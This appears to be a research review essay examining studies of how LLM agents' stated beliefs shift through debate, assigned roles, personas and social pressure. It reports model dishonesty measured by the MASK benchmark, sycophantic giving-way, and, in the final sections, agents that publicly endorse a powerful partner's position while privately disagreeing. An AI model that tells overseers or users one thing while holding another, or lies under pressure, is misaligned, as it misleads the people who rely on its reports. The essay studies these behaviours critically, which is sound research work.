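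The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, weakens the persuasion result because it tended to pick the same stance on a given question no matter who argued for it. Its verdicts on the same question agreed 84.5% of the time in simultaneous debates, 85.9% in sequential ones and 77.7% in consultancies. Coin tosses would score about 58% on this measure in the simultaneous format, which had 24 verdicts per question. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

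If the judge usually shares the debaters' priors, debaters will win more often when they argue for those priors, even if belief does nothing for their speeches. Suppose that the judge favours one stance on each question and picks it 84.5% of the time, and that this stance matches the debater's prior on 90% of questions. The debater's win rate when it argues for its prior is then

0.90 × 0.845 + 0.10 × 0.155 = 0.776

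and when it argues against its prior, 22.4%. That is a gap of more than 200 Elo points without any effect of belief on the arguments. The 90% is invented, but four models from three companies gave stable answers to these questions, many of which have a fairly obvious answer, and a fifth model would probably agree with most of them.

Asking the judge for its own answers beforehand, and looking only at the questions on which it disagrees with the debater, would fix this problem. Carro and colleagues propose measuring judges' priors in future work. They claim that the result supports a central premise of AI debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but the evidence for this claim is weak until someone measures those priors.

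The quality ratings are harder to explain away in this way. If GPT-5-chat also shared the debaters' priors, a bias towards those priors should have raised its ratings of the arguments supporting them, but it rated the opposing arguments higher. However, it is only one model, and human readers may judge arguments differently. If its ratings are right, readers who assume the better-written argument is the sincere one will be wrong more often than not.

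### Answers before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues did not ask the debaters for their views again afterwards. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked a model the same question before and after a conversation of up to ten rounds. They used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 borderline requests that one model would fulfil and another refuse, and ran each debate three times. Each model was told in its prompt that the other agent would start with an opposing view, and was invited to argue for its own. The models were therefore defending their earlier answers, which is quite different from arguing an assigned side.

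The researchers measured three things. For the stated belief, the model chose between two opposing statements. For the degree of agreement, it gave a number from 0 to 100. For behaviour, it decided what to do in a concrete situation, and another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which statement the decision fitted. The agreement score counts movement away from the model's starting side as positive:

shift = later score − earlier score, if the earlier score was below 50

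shift = earlier score − later score, if it was above 50

A model that drops from 80 to 55 has shifted by 25 points, and one that rises from 80 to 90 has shifted by −10.

| Model | Stated belief changed | Mean shift in agreement | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 29.2 points | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 18.0 points | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 19.1 points | 40.0% |
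| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 13.4 points | 17.8% |

GPT-5 dropped its own answer more than half the time after arguing for it. If writing arguments for an answer makes a model more likely to keep it, the opponent's arguments had a larger effect in this experiment. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because each model both wrote speeches and read its opponent's.

The percentages also include answers that would have changed anyway. Geng and colleagues chose questions on which models disagree, and a single model is likely to answer those questions inconsistently too. Carro and colleagues discarded such questions for that reason. Asking each question twice with an unrelated conversation in between would give a baseline to subtract. Instability alone is unlikely to explain the mean shifts in agreement, though, because random changes would sometimes move a model further towards its own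 side, and those shifts count as negative.

Half the questions were requests that a model might refuse. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused these requests and tended to persuade the other model that they were harmful. Some of GPT-5's changes may therefore reflect new caution about a request rather than a new opinion on a moral question.

The models' stated beliefs and behaviour changed by different amounts. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behaviour in 40.0% of cases but its stated belief in only 24.9%, while GPT-5 changed its stated belief more. In a related task, where only one of the two models tried to persuade the other, stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. An agent's stated belief after a debate therefore does not reliably predict how it will act on the same issue.

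### Essays for and against Putin

An experimenter can isolate the effect of writing by removing the opponent. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) borrowed a procedure from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. In that research, people who agree to write an essay against their own opinion often move towards the essay's position afterwards. They move much less, or not at all, if someone orders them to write it.

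Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution as a control. They told the model that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful. In the same conversation, GPT-4o then rated Putin on four seven-point scales. The researchers described this as an unrelated task and told the model to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge of Putin and the world.

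The ratings still shifted in the direction of the essays. Measured in standard deviations across all 150 conversations, the average rating was +1.04 after a favourable essay, 0.00 after the control and −1.03 after a hostile one. On the question about Putin's overall leadership, ratings were 1.5 points higher after favourable essays than after hostile ones, according to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025).

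Lehr and colleagues stress that these effects are far larger than any in people. They measure the effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread within each group, and the d between favourable and hostile essays was 3.8. People's answers vary because they hold different opinions of Putin, but 50 conversations with one model start from the same opinion and vary little, which makes d larger. A shift of 1.5 points on a seven-point scale is substantial, but the large d doesn't show that GPT-4o is more suggestible than a person.

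A second experiment, with 900 conversations, tested whether choice mattered. Half the prompts offered a free choice of essay and half demanded a particular one. Average ratings after favourable and hostile essays differed by 2.32 standard deviations with the choice and 1.76 without it. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the essays to see whether the "chosen" ones were better written, but controlling for quality did not reduce the effect of choice. They conclude that GPT-4o shows a functional analogue of human selfhood, though they leave open how closely the process resembles the human one.

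However, about three quarters of the effect appeared even when GPT-4o had no choice about which side to argue. People's views change little when they are told which side to argue, so most of the change in GPT-4o's ratings needs another explanation.

### The essay stays in the context

An obvious possible explanation for the shift is that the essay was still in the conversation when the model rated Putin. A page of praise for Putin makes a favourable rating a more probable continuation. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect, after the text a model can take into account when it writes. They accept that it may explain part of the shift, but argue that it doesn't explain why the shift grows when the prompt offers a choice.

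Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested whether the model had to write the essay itself for its ratings to change. They repeated the first experiment three times, with the user supplying the essay in some conversations. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position whether the model or the user had written it. This held in the chat interface, through the API, and when a single message contained the whole exchange.

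So GPT-4o's ratings can shift even when it hasn't argued anything. That is a serious problem for the claim that the model was reconciling its attitude with its own behaviour. The shift could still be larger when the model writes the argument itself. Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first experiment, so they have no new data on choice.

Cummins and colleagues explain the effect of choice by saying that everything a model does depends on its context, and that small changes of wording often have large and unintuitive effects on its output. This is true, but it would fit any result, so it isn't a prediction. The narrower idea, that praise in the context produces praise in the rating, is testable but does not predict the effect of choice. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that they treated the model as a person, pointing out that they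 claimed only that it mimics human dissonance. They also say that their new data invalidate the criticism.

An agent carries only text from one call to the next, which resolves part of the disagreement. Any change in GPT-4o's ratings must therefore come from text in the current conversation, but we still don't know which features of that text matter: its content, the label that says who wrote it, or the sentence about free choice. Varying all three in one experiment would answer this. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) sets out part of such a design for moral questions. It plants a position in the conversation and attributes it to the model itself, to the user or to another AI, then checks whether the planted position has become more probable than the model's original answer and whether it survives a counter-argument.

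In another experiment, Geng and colleagues had Grok 4 read conservative books, and it then changed its answers to a set of political questions in 90% of cases. When they blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question, the figure stayed between 83% and 90%. The general drift of a long text was apparently enough to change the answers, which makes it less surprising that an essay could sway a rating despite an instruction to ignore it.

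A model may also reproduce a famous finding because its training text describes it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a unanimous group gives an obviously wrong answer. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, none of the models conformed measurably. When it did, GPT-OSS-120B started following the group, sometimes stating the correct answer and then overriding it, while two Llama models still did not. The essay prompts didn't name a theory, but they closely followed the standard wording of dissonance experiments, so recall could account for some of the effect of choice. Repeating the study with unfamiliar wording would help rule that out.

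*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) put agents through three classic experiments as simulated subjects, including one in which people have to praise a boring task. Agents built around psychological theories of attitude change shifted their attitudes, while a minimal agent showed no change in any condition. Whether an agent's attitude shifts after arguing thus depends on how the agent is built as well as on what it has just said.

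A model asked in a fresh conversation after a debate gives its prior answer again, so researchers must include the transcript when they ask if they want to see any effect of the speeches. They could test how much of that effect comes from having taken part by changing the speaker labels in the same transcript and showing it to a copy of the model.

### Statements under pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure honesty separately from accuracy, which many earlier tests had confused. A model that thinks a bridge opened in 1895 and says so is honest, even if the bridge opened in 1912, but it is dishonest if it thinks 1912 and says 1895. The benchmark prompts the model for its belief separately from pressuring it to say something false, so that the pressure is less likely to influence the stated belief, then checks whether the two replies contradict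 each other.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of example in the benchmark, which has over 1,500 in total. Some give the model a reason to deny a well-known fact. Others are requests to invent statistics, write disinformation, continue a draft that contains falsehoods or stand by a falsehood the model has already told. In the sixth kind, the prompt supplies private facts and encourages the model to misrepresent them to the user. These examples include no separate question about belief because the facts are already in the prompt, and the test assumes that the model accepts them.

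Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that leading models often lied under pressure despite doing well on truthfulness tests. A limited search turned up no MASK scores for models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether these findings still hold.

Like the models whose contradictions MASK counts, a debater with an assigned side says things that differ from its prior answer. In a formal debate this counts as advocacy, because the judge knows the sides were assigned and can discount the speeches accordingly. A user who receives a false account from an assistant usually has no such warning, so the same kind of gap counts as a lie.

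## Roles and personas

An agent assigned a side is told which answer to defend, but an agent given a role, such as a nationality or a character, has to work out which answer fits the role. It may then give that answer instead of the one it would give if simply asked, so readers can mistake the role's answer for the agent's own. Sometimes the agent's own answer overrides the role, and an agent told to defend a statement attacks it. Discounting that text as role-play is also a mistake, because it reflects the agent's own answer.

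Role fidelity is how closely an agent's text follows the stance its role prescribes. It describes only the text, so an agent with perfect role fidelity may or may not give that stance as its answer when asked privately.

### Three advocates for political statements

*When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) measured role fidelity in TRUST, a pipeline that grades political statements. TRUST uses three advocates, one critical, one balanced and one charitable, each running on a different company's model. They score every statement from −2 to +2 for factual argument, respect towards opponents and emotional appeal, and a program combines the scores into a grade from A to E. The charitable advocate is meant to ensure that the grade reflects the best case for a statement as well as the objections to it.

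The test used 30 English statements, such as the claim that a $20 minimum wage would reduce poverty without significant job losses. Each advocate received a fact-check report and assessed every statement five times, which produced 150 texts per role. Another model, Mistral Large, was then prompted to classify each text as an attempt to legitimise the statement, an attempt to delegitimise it, or neither, regardless of vocabulary. A text counted as faithful if its classification matched the assigned role.

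To capture the direction of any drift, Dietrich codes critical as −1, balanced as 0 and charitable as +1, and averages the differences over N texts:

directional drift = sum of (classified role − assigned role) / N

The critical advocate, Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept to its role in 80% of texts and the balanced one, GPT-5.2, in 89%. The charitable advocate, Claude Sonnet 4.6, managed only 10%. The classifier labelled 15 of its texts charitable, 66 balanced and 69 critical, so its drift was

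[69 × (−2) + 66 × (−1)] / 150 = −1.36

on a scale where −2 would mean that every text attacked the statement.

Much of this comes from the prompt, which included instructions to give the benefit of the doubt and score higher in doubtful cases, but also a rule that the fact-check always takes precedence. Once a fact-check has refuted a statement, little doubt remains for a charitable reader to resolve in its favour. The classifier's definition of charitable was more demanding because it included looking for arguments in the statement's favour. Many of the 135 texts classified as unfaithful may therefore have followed their instructions quite well.

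### When the facts oppose the role

Dietrich then rewrote the charitable prompt to tell the advocate to look for a valid core, an understandable intention or a legitimate political context even where the fact-check contradicted the statement. Under this prompt, Claude's fidelity was 39%. A separate test of the critical advocate, also with 150 texts, gave an overall rate of 52%. Both rates depended almost entirely on how the advocate had scored the statement for factual argument.

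| Advocate's score for factual argument | Charitable advocate (Claude) in role | Critical advocate (Gemini) in role |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | no texts | 100% of 22 |
| −1 (selectively distorted) | 0% of 75 | 78% of 72 |
| 0 (opinion or unverifiable) | 51% of 35 | 0% of 2 |
| +1 (largely plausible) | 100% of 40 | 0% of 32 |
| +2 (factually verified) | no texts | 0% of 22 |

Another table in the paper divides Claude's texts slightly differently, with 71 at −1 and four at +2, but only the counts above reproduce the overall 39%. The role failed at −1, where the drift of −1.76 means that 57 of the 75 texts attacked the statement and 18 took no side.

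Dietrich calls the pattern "epistemic role override" and concludes that better prompts can only move the failures around. The evidence is weaker than the 100% and 0% figures suggest, because each advocate supplied the scores itself. An advocate that scores a statement as distorted will usually explain the distortion, and a classifier will label that explanation an attack. The perfect split could therefore show only that Claude's scores agreed with its own reasoning. Sorting the statements by an independent accuracy rating would avoid this problem.

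The scores are also part of the role, since the prompt told the advocate to score generously. When Mistral Large played the charitable advocate on the same English statements, it gave a score of −1 in only 32 of 144 texts, while Claude did so in half. If a model plays the role by raising scores, only its harshest cases remain at −1. Mistral still stayed in role in 31% of its −1 texts, so the floor that Claude hit isn't common to all models.

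Mistral's overall fidelity was 67%, well above Claude's 39%, but Mistral was also the classifier and had written the final version of the fact-check reports. Dietrich chose it to classify the original pipeline because it was not one of the three advocates there. That reason doesn't apply here, where Mistral is one of the models being compared. It may recognise its own way of being charitable more easily. A different classifier or human readers could easily check this.

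Dietrich also sees an asymmetry between the roles. At a score of −1, the critical advocate kept to its role 78% of the time and the charitable one never did. Dietrich compares this with Karl Popper's view that one counterexample can refute a general claim while no number of confirmations can prove it. But a distorted statement is easier to criticize than to read charitably. When each role is tested on statements that count against it, neither advocate ever keeps to its role, and the asymmetry disappears.

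It is unclear whether the facts that overrode the role came from the model's training or from the report in its prompt. Replacing Gemini with Perplexity as the fact-checker raised the average number of contradictions reported per German statement from 1.3 to 2.5, and Claude's fidelity in German fell from 48% to 33%. This suggests that the facts came from the report, but in English the same replacement raised Claude's fidelity from 39% to 45%. To show that a model's own answer overrides its role, researchers would have to remove the role and ask the same model whether each statement is true, once with the report and once without it.

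Carro and colleagues' debaters had little trouble arguing against their prior answers, but their prompts assigned them a side and the questions had no agreed answer. Claude's role was to be generous about claims that a document in its prompt contradicted. How closely a model follows its role probably depends on how firm the instruction is and how strong the evidence against the role's position is, and the two studies differ in both respects.

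### National personas before, during and after discussion

In a group, the other agents' messages can also draw an agent away from its role. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, studied this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, now several generations old. They gave each agent in a group of five a national identity and a question from an international opinion survey. Each agent answered in private, discussed the question with the group and answered in private again. The researchers excluded agents whose first answer did not fit the survey results for their country. The first private answers therefore already reflected the personas, and we don't know what the model would have said without a nationality.

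Agents occasionally stated the wrong nationality. The researchers searched the transcripts for phrases such as "As an X agent" where X did not match the agent's own identity. They found about one case per 200 messages when they prompted the agents to collaborate, and roughly one per 5,500 (0.018%) when they prompted them to debate and stand by their views. The search would miss an agent that argued like a citizen of another country without naming its new identity.

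Some agents ended with an opinion that no agent had voiced before. This happened in 1.64% of final answers after collaboration and 1.1% after debate. Baltaji and colleagues call this confabulation, but the rates are low enough that ordinary variation between replies could explain them. They write in their abstract that instructions to debate make agents less constant, yet the rates of confabulation and mistaken nationality were both lower in debate.

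Agents changed their answers far more often than they lost their identities. In debates that began with four agents against one, 46% of the lone dissenters gave a different private answer afterwards, and 88% of those who changed now agreed with the group's conclusion. These figures alone may overstate the group's influence, because 31% of the agents in the majority also changed their answers, as did 15% of agents in groups that had agreed unanimously from the start. The dissenters' rate of change was only about 15 percentage points higher than that of the majority in their own groups.

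Agents that held a minority opinion and spoke first tended to change their stated view before any other agent had spoken, apparently because the prompt named the other participants' nationalities. A persona thus affects what other agents say, as well as what the agent playing it says.

### A label that outlasts its position

An agent can also keep its role in name while its position changes. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, had agents debate philosophical questions from assigned outlooks. In ten debates on whether free will exists, an Empiricist faced a Supernaturalist whose opening case relied on a non-physical soul. All the agents used the same model, o4-mini. Each one kept a list of its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, with a strength between 0 and 1 for each. From the n claims on the list, the program calculated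 the strength of the agent's overall thesis:

thesis strength = average claim strength × n / (n + 1)

For example, three claims with an average strength of 0.8 give a thesis strength of 0.6. In each of five rounds, the agents challenged items on each other's lists, an AI judge ruled on the challenges, and the agents revised their lists.

When the judge applied only standards of logic and evidence, the Supernaturalist's thesis strength fell from 0.53 to an average of 0.35, while the Empiricist's fell only from 0.50 to 0.46. The claims about the soul were usually dropped first, after the Empiricist objected that nobody could test them. The Supernaturalist then rebuilt its case on empirical research, and its evidence grew from two items to an average of 8.7. By the final round, the agent that the program still listed as the Supernaturalist was arguing from neuroscience and had become, as Giovannelli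 and Kent put it, "philosophically unrecognizable from its opening position".

The agent's behaviour was consistent with its prompt, which described the outlook as a way of analysing the question and did not require it to defend fixed conclusions. The falling strength does not show that the agent lost confidence, because the rules required an agent to weaken its position each time the judge upheld a challenge and prevented it from raising an existing strength on its own initiative. When the judge applied only an ethics of duty and left most challenges unresolved, the same persona finished at 0.52. The position that the label stood for at the end therefore depended heavily on the judge.

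The researchers inferred the change of position from their own reading of the debates. Running a stance classifier like Dietrich's after every round could show when and how often an agent's position departs from its label. Without such a check, a user who sees an Empiricist and a Supernaturalist agree may take it for agreement between two outlooks when one agent has already stopped arguing from its assigned outlook.

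### What a persona would do and what it does

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' advance predictions of how their characters would behave with how the characters behaved in the Trust Game, a standard economic experiment. In the game, the first player receives $10 and sends any part of it to a second player. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player decides how much to return. Three open models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Gemma 2 27B) took the first player's role as invented people with different ages, politics and personalities.

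At the population level, the researchers asked each model how a trait would affect the amount sent, then had it play 50 personas. They compared the predicted order of the trait's levels with the order in the games, using Spearman's rank correlation. For k levels without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / [k × (k² − 1)]

A ρ of 1 means the predicted and actual orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a model predicts that very open people send the most, moderately open people less and closed people the least, but in the games the first two groups swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

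When the models read the rules and estimated the amounts in dollars, the median correlation over nine traits was 0.83 for Gemma, 0.50 for the larger Llama and 0.00 for the smaller one. When they ranked each trait's levels by "interpersonal trust" without being told about the game, the medians were 0.80, 0.49 and 0.80. Adding the rules to that ranking question lowered two medians to 0.40 and left the third almost unchanged. These figures are coarse because most traits have few levels. US citizenship has only two, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1.

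The models also misjudged how much each trait matters. The researchers calculated the share of the variation in payments that a trait explained, both in the models' predictions and in the games. For openness, all three models predicted the right order, but the shares implied by their dollar estimates were off by 0.54 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mannekote and colleagues found that dollar estimates generally exaggerated the effects of traits, so a model may describe open and closed people as behaving very differently and then play them similarly in the games.

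At the individual level, a model forecast what it would send as one particular persona over up to six rounds. Its opponent always returned a fixed sum of $1, $3 or $5, or whatever it had if that was less. The measure is the average size of the error over R rounds:

mean absolute error = sum of |forecast − amount sent| / R

If a model forecasts $5, $5 and $4 and sends $5, $7 and $8, the errors are $0, $2 and $4, and the mean is $2. For most combinations of model and opponent, forecasts were less accurate for later rounds. Some of this is expected, because a player that departs from its forecast in the second round faces a different history in the third. However, the smaller Llama's errors stayed flat or fell slightly against the two more generous opponents.

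Mannekote and colleagues put each model's own predictions about traits into its prompt before it played, with mixed results. The correlation between prediction and behaviour rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. None of the three models followed the predictions well when the researchers altered them slightly. The researchers suggest that models trained to reason at length may be more consistent, but they did not test any.

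These agents made their predictions under no pressure and had nothing to gain by misstating them. An agent's words and actions can evidently differ even when it has no motive to mislead, so a mismatch between two of its answers is not enough to show that it concealed something.

### Judging from inside or outside the role

The grammatical person of a question can change a model's answer. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and formally acknowledge any reply that changes it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. Eight models judged every reply in two ways. In the first-person version, the model played the poster and decided whether its "own" view had changed. In the third-person version, it predicted as an observer whether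 the poster's view would change.

As observers, all eight models judged fewer replies to be persuasive. The largest reversal came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the first person, 8.0% of its judgments wrongly rejected a successful reply and 37.6% wrongly accepted a failed one. In the third person, the figures were 38.2% and 8.6%. Half the replies had succeeded, so the share that it accepted was

first person: 50 − 8.0 + 37.6 = 79.6%

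third person: 50 − 38.2 + 8.6 = 20.4%

The change of perspective made the model much harder to convince but no better at telling good replies from bad ones. Its total error rate rose only slightly, from 45.6% to 46.8%.

None of the models was good at this in the first place. In the first person, their agreement with the posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and with half the replies successful it works out as

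kappa = 2 × share of correct judgments − 1

The best model, GPT-5.5, was therefore right about 59% of the time.

Chen and colleagues attribute the shift to sycophancy. In their view, a model playing the poster tends to give way because the challenger's argument is addressed to it, whereas the argument isn't addressed to an observer. They point out that people usually err in the other direction and think others are easier to persuade than themselves. Another possible explanation is that the two questions call for different knowledge. An observer predicting what happens on a forum should consider how often replies there succeed, and most presumably fail. The models were not told that half the replies in this collection had worked, so it would have been reasonable for an observer to doubt that any given reply had succeeded.

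In either case, asking an agent "Has this changed your mind?" is a poor way to find out whether its answer has changed, because the model has to judge whether it was persuaded. Repeating the original question, as Geng and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### Experts, laypeople and reported confidence

A persona can also affect how confident an agent says it is. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B multiple-choice science questions ranging from high-school to expert level. They asked each model how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, and had it answer them in a separate call.

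Asking for the answer and the confidence in separate calls was enough to make GPT-4o much better calibrated. On expert-level chemistry questions, it got 35.0% right when it gave both together, and its calibration error, the average distance between confidence and accuracy, was 48.5 points. With separate calls, it got 37.8% right and the error fell to 16.1 points. Producing an answer seems to raise a model's confidence in it, much as writing speeches may have raised the debaters' bets on winning.

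The researchers then had the models estimate and answer as an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. They calculated how much a persona inflates confidence beyond the model's usual error:

overplacement = (confidence − accuracy in the persona) − (confidence − accuracy without it)

Suppose a model expects to answer 7 out of 10 questions correctly and gets 6 right, an overestimate of 1. In the role of an expert, it expects 9 and still gets 6, so its overplacement is 3 − 1 = 2. In the role of a layperson, it expects 4 and gets 6, so its overplacement is −2 − 1 = −3.

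All three models had positive scores as experts and negative scores as laypeople, although their accuracy was similar in every role. Demographic personas similarly changed the models' reported confidence but had little effect on their accuracy. The models reported more confidence as an Asian person than as a member of other racial groups, less as a woman than as a person of another gender, and more as a middle-aged person than as a younger or older one. Xu and colleagues interpret these differences as stereotypes. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond less strongly or differently.

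Models given the layperson persona played the role only in part. A convincing layperson would be less confident and would also get more of the expert questions wrong, but the models changed only their confidence. If a system gives more weight to confident agents, an agent can therefore gain influence because its prompt calls it an expert, even though it knows nothing more. Asking the same model for its confidence without the persona would show how much the persona changes it.

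## The same agent asked in public and off the record

A role can also give someone else power over an agent. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues tested whether an agent in this position recommends something different when the more powerful party can see the recommendation. They compared the agent's public and confidential replies at each turn.

### Unequal partners

In each of three scenarios, two copies of the same model play colleagues who must make a decision. In one, an early-career academic and a senior co-author consider whether to submit a manuscript before every experiment is finished. In another, a mid-level manager and a senior leader sit on a committee that may promote a candidate the leader sponsors. In the last, the policy director of an environmental group and the chair of its coalition discuss whether to endorse a climate bill with weak enforcement. The less powerful colleague speaks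 first in each of five rounds.

Each scenario has five versions. The baseline describes only the roles and the decision. Two "alignment-inducing" versions give the weaker partner a reason to agree, either a past favour or a future dependence. For example, the senior co-author, who dislikes rushed papers, will lead the junior's tenure committee. Two "persona-reinforcing" versions add a past event or a future prospect that supports the weaker partner's own leaning. In one of these, a rival group published first while the junior academic was delaying an earlier paper. None of the prompts tells an agent to agree with, persuade or please anyone.

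At every turn, the program makes four calls in a fixed order: a confidential survey, a confidential reply, a public survey and a public reply. Each reply opens with one of two labels, such as "submit now" or "delay submission", and only the public reply enters the shared history. Ten models, three scenarios, five versions and five repeats make 750 conversations of 40 calls each.

The mismatch rate compares only the labels. For each model and version, it covers 75 turns by the weaker partner, five from each of 15 conversations.

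### How often the replies differed

The weaker partner's mismatch rate rose from 2.8% at baseline to 39.9% when agreement was useful, while the stronger partner's rate stayed below 1% in both cases.

| Model | Baseline | Past favour | Future dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.4% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
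| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.0% | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5 | 5.4% | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4 | 0.0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues give the 39.9% a standard error of 1.3 points, which is correct if the 1,500 turns are independent. But the turns come from only 300 conversations, and an agent whose replies differ in one round often continues that way. If all five turns in each conversation gave the same result, the standard error would be about 2.8 points, which is still small compared with the 37-point rise. The more serious limit is that there were only three scenarios, so we don't know how the models would behave in others.

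The mismatch rate misses any effect of the relationship that appears in both public and private replies. When it would depend on the stronger partner in the future, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with that partner in 36.0% of its public replies and 26.7% of its confidential ones, up from 1.3% of each at baseline, so most of its shift appeared in both channels. Across all ten models, agreement rose from 1.6% to 48.8% in public and from 2.5% to 17.9% in private. The private rise looks more like acceptance than compliance, although an agent may give way in private for the same career reasons as in public.

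Of the 598 mismatches in the alignment-inducing versions, 531 combined public agreement with private disagreement, and 67 combined public disagreement with private agreement. In one of Grok 4's conversations, the manager stressed formal criteria in public but privately supported the promotion out of gratitude to the senior leader. The private reply was the more accommodating one, so private replies may not always reflect the agent's independent judgment.

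### The reasons and the surveys

Two replies could open with different labels but give nearly the same reasons, so the researchers removed the labels and compared the remaining text in two ways. First, they converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Average similarity fell from 0.730 at baseline to 0.660 when agreement was useful.

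The second method uses a classifier trained for natural language inference, which estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The average share it assigned to contradiction rose from 2.1% to 19.4%, and the share it assigned to implication fell from 32.7% to 15.3%. About 65% remained neutral throughout. Opposite recommendations therefore often came with reasons that did not contradict each other. In all five rounds of one conversation, DeepSeek's policy director endorsed the climate bill publicly and rejected it privately. The director complained about the missing enforcement rules in both settings, but presented them in public as something to fix later and in private as a reason to refuse.

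The surveys asked for agreement with 15 statements on a scale from −2 to +2. Some concerned the discussion, some the merits of the decision and some the social cost of disagreeing. The shift between channels is a percentage of the scale's full range:

shift = 100 × (confidential score − public score) / 4

When agreement was useful, the weaker partner's average shift was −2.0% on statements about the discussion, −0.9% on the merits and +3.2% on social costs. The last figure is only about an eighth of a point, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's shift on social costs was 16.3%, or two thirds of a point. The average for the merits probably understates the effect because shifts in opposite directions cancel out across scenarios. For example, a junior academic who privately wants to submit should rate submission higher off the record, while a manager who privately opposes a promotion should rate it lower.

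Counting the answers that differ avoids this cancellation. The confidential and public scores differed in 35.8% of pairs at baseline and 53.9% when agreement was useful. The baseline figure is high because each survey is a fresh call, and how strongly a model agrees with a statement varies between calls. The two scores fell on opposite sides of neutral in only 6.6% of pairs when agreement was useful, up from 2.6% at baseline. The weaker partners changed their recommendations much more readily than their survey answers. This makes sense if an agent can publicly recommend a promotion while admitting that the evidence for it is thin.

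### A manager who owes a favour

In one conversation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played the mid-level manager. The senior leader had once secured this manager's own promotion. In the first round, the manager opposed the candidate both in public and in private. From the second round on, it supported the promotion in public and opposed it in private. In the last round, it explained confidentially that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although the evidence for promotion was still insufficient.

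Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues call this pattern "latent objective emergence", meaning that an agent's output becomes organised around a social aim that nobody gave it. In other confidential replies, agents mention tenure or access to coalition funding. The researchers present these replies as examples and do not report how often agents named such a motive in confidence.

The agent's explanation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the agent had no memory of the earlier calls. It read its public replies in the transcript and a prompt that described the favour, then wrote a reason that fitted both. Public and off-the-record answers rarely differed in the versions that gave the weaker partner no reason to agree, which is better evidence that the favour mattered.

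### Why the persona-reinforcing versions matter

The persona-reinforcing versions make it unlikely that extra detail about the characters alone explains the result, for example by making a model write more dramatically or less consistently. Those versions also add personal history or future stakes, but the weaker partner's mismatch rate in them was only 0.5%. An offer of confidentiality is also not enough on its own to make a model reverse its recommendation, because every version included the offer.

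Two of these versions are an especially demanding test because they mention the social risk of dissent. In the manager's prompt, opposing the senior leader's candidate could affect how others see the agent's judgment, but the agent may also be blamed if the candidate fails. The policy director faces similar risks. The mismatch rate across the versions with a future prospect was still below 1%. Mentioning a social risk was evidently not enough to produce frequent mismatches when other consequences supported the agent's own leaning.

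Besides applying pressure, one of the alignment-inducing prompts tells the policy director that its organisation once had private reservations about the chair's strategy, supported it in public and later received a large share of coalition funding. This is a rewarded example of the behaviour that the study measures, and an agent may simply imitate it. But imitation can't explain the overall result, because the manuscript scenario produced the most divergence and its prompts contain no such example. Removing the example from the climate prompt would show how much it contributes there.

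### Whether confidentiality invites a confession

The main objection to the design is that the word "confidential" is itself a cue to confess, since people who speak off the record in novels and interviews usually reveal something. The persona-reinforcing versions do not fully rule this out, because a character whose interests and opinions agree has nothing to confess. The cue may work only when the character has a motive to hide its opinion in public, as it does in the alignment-inducing versions.

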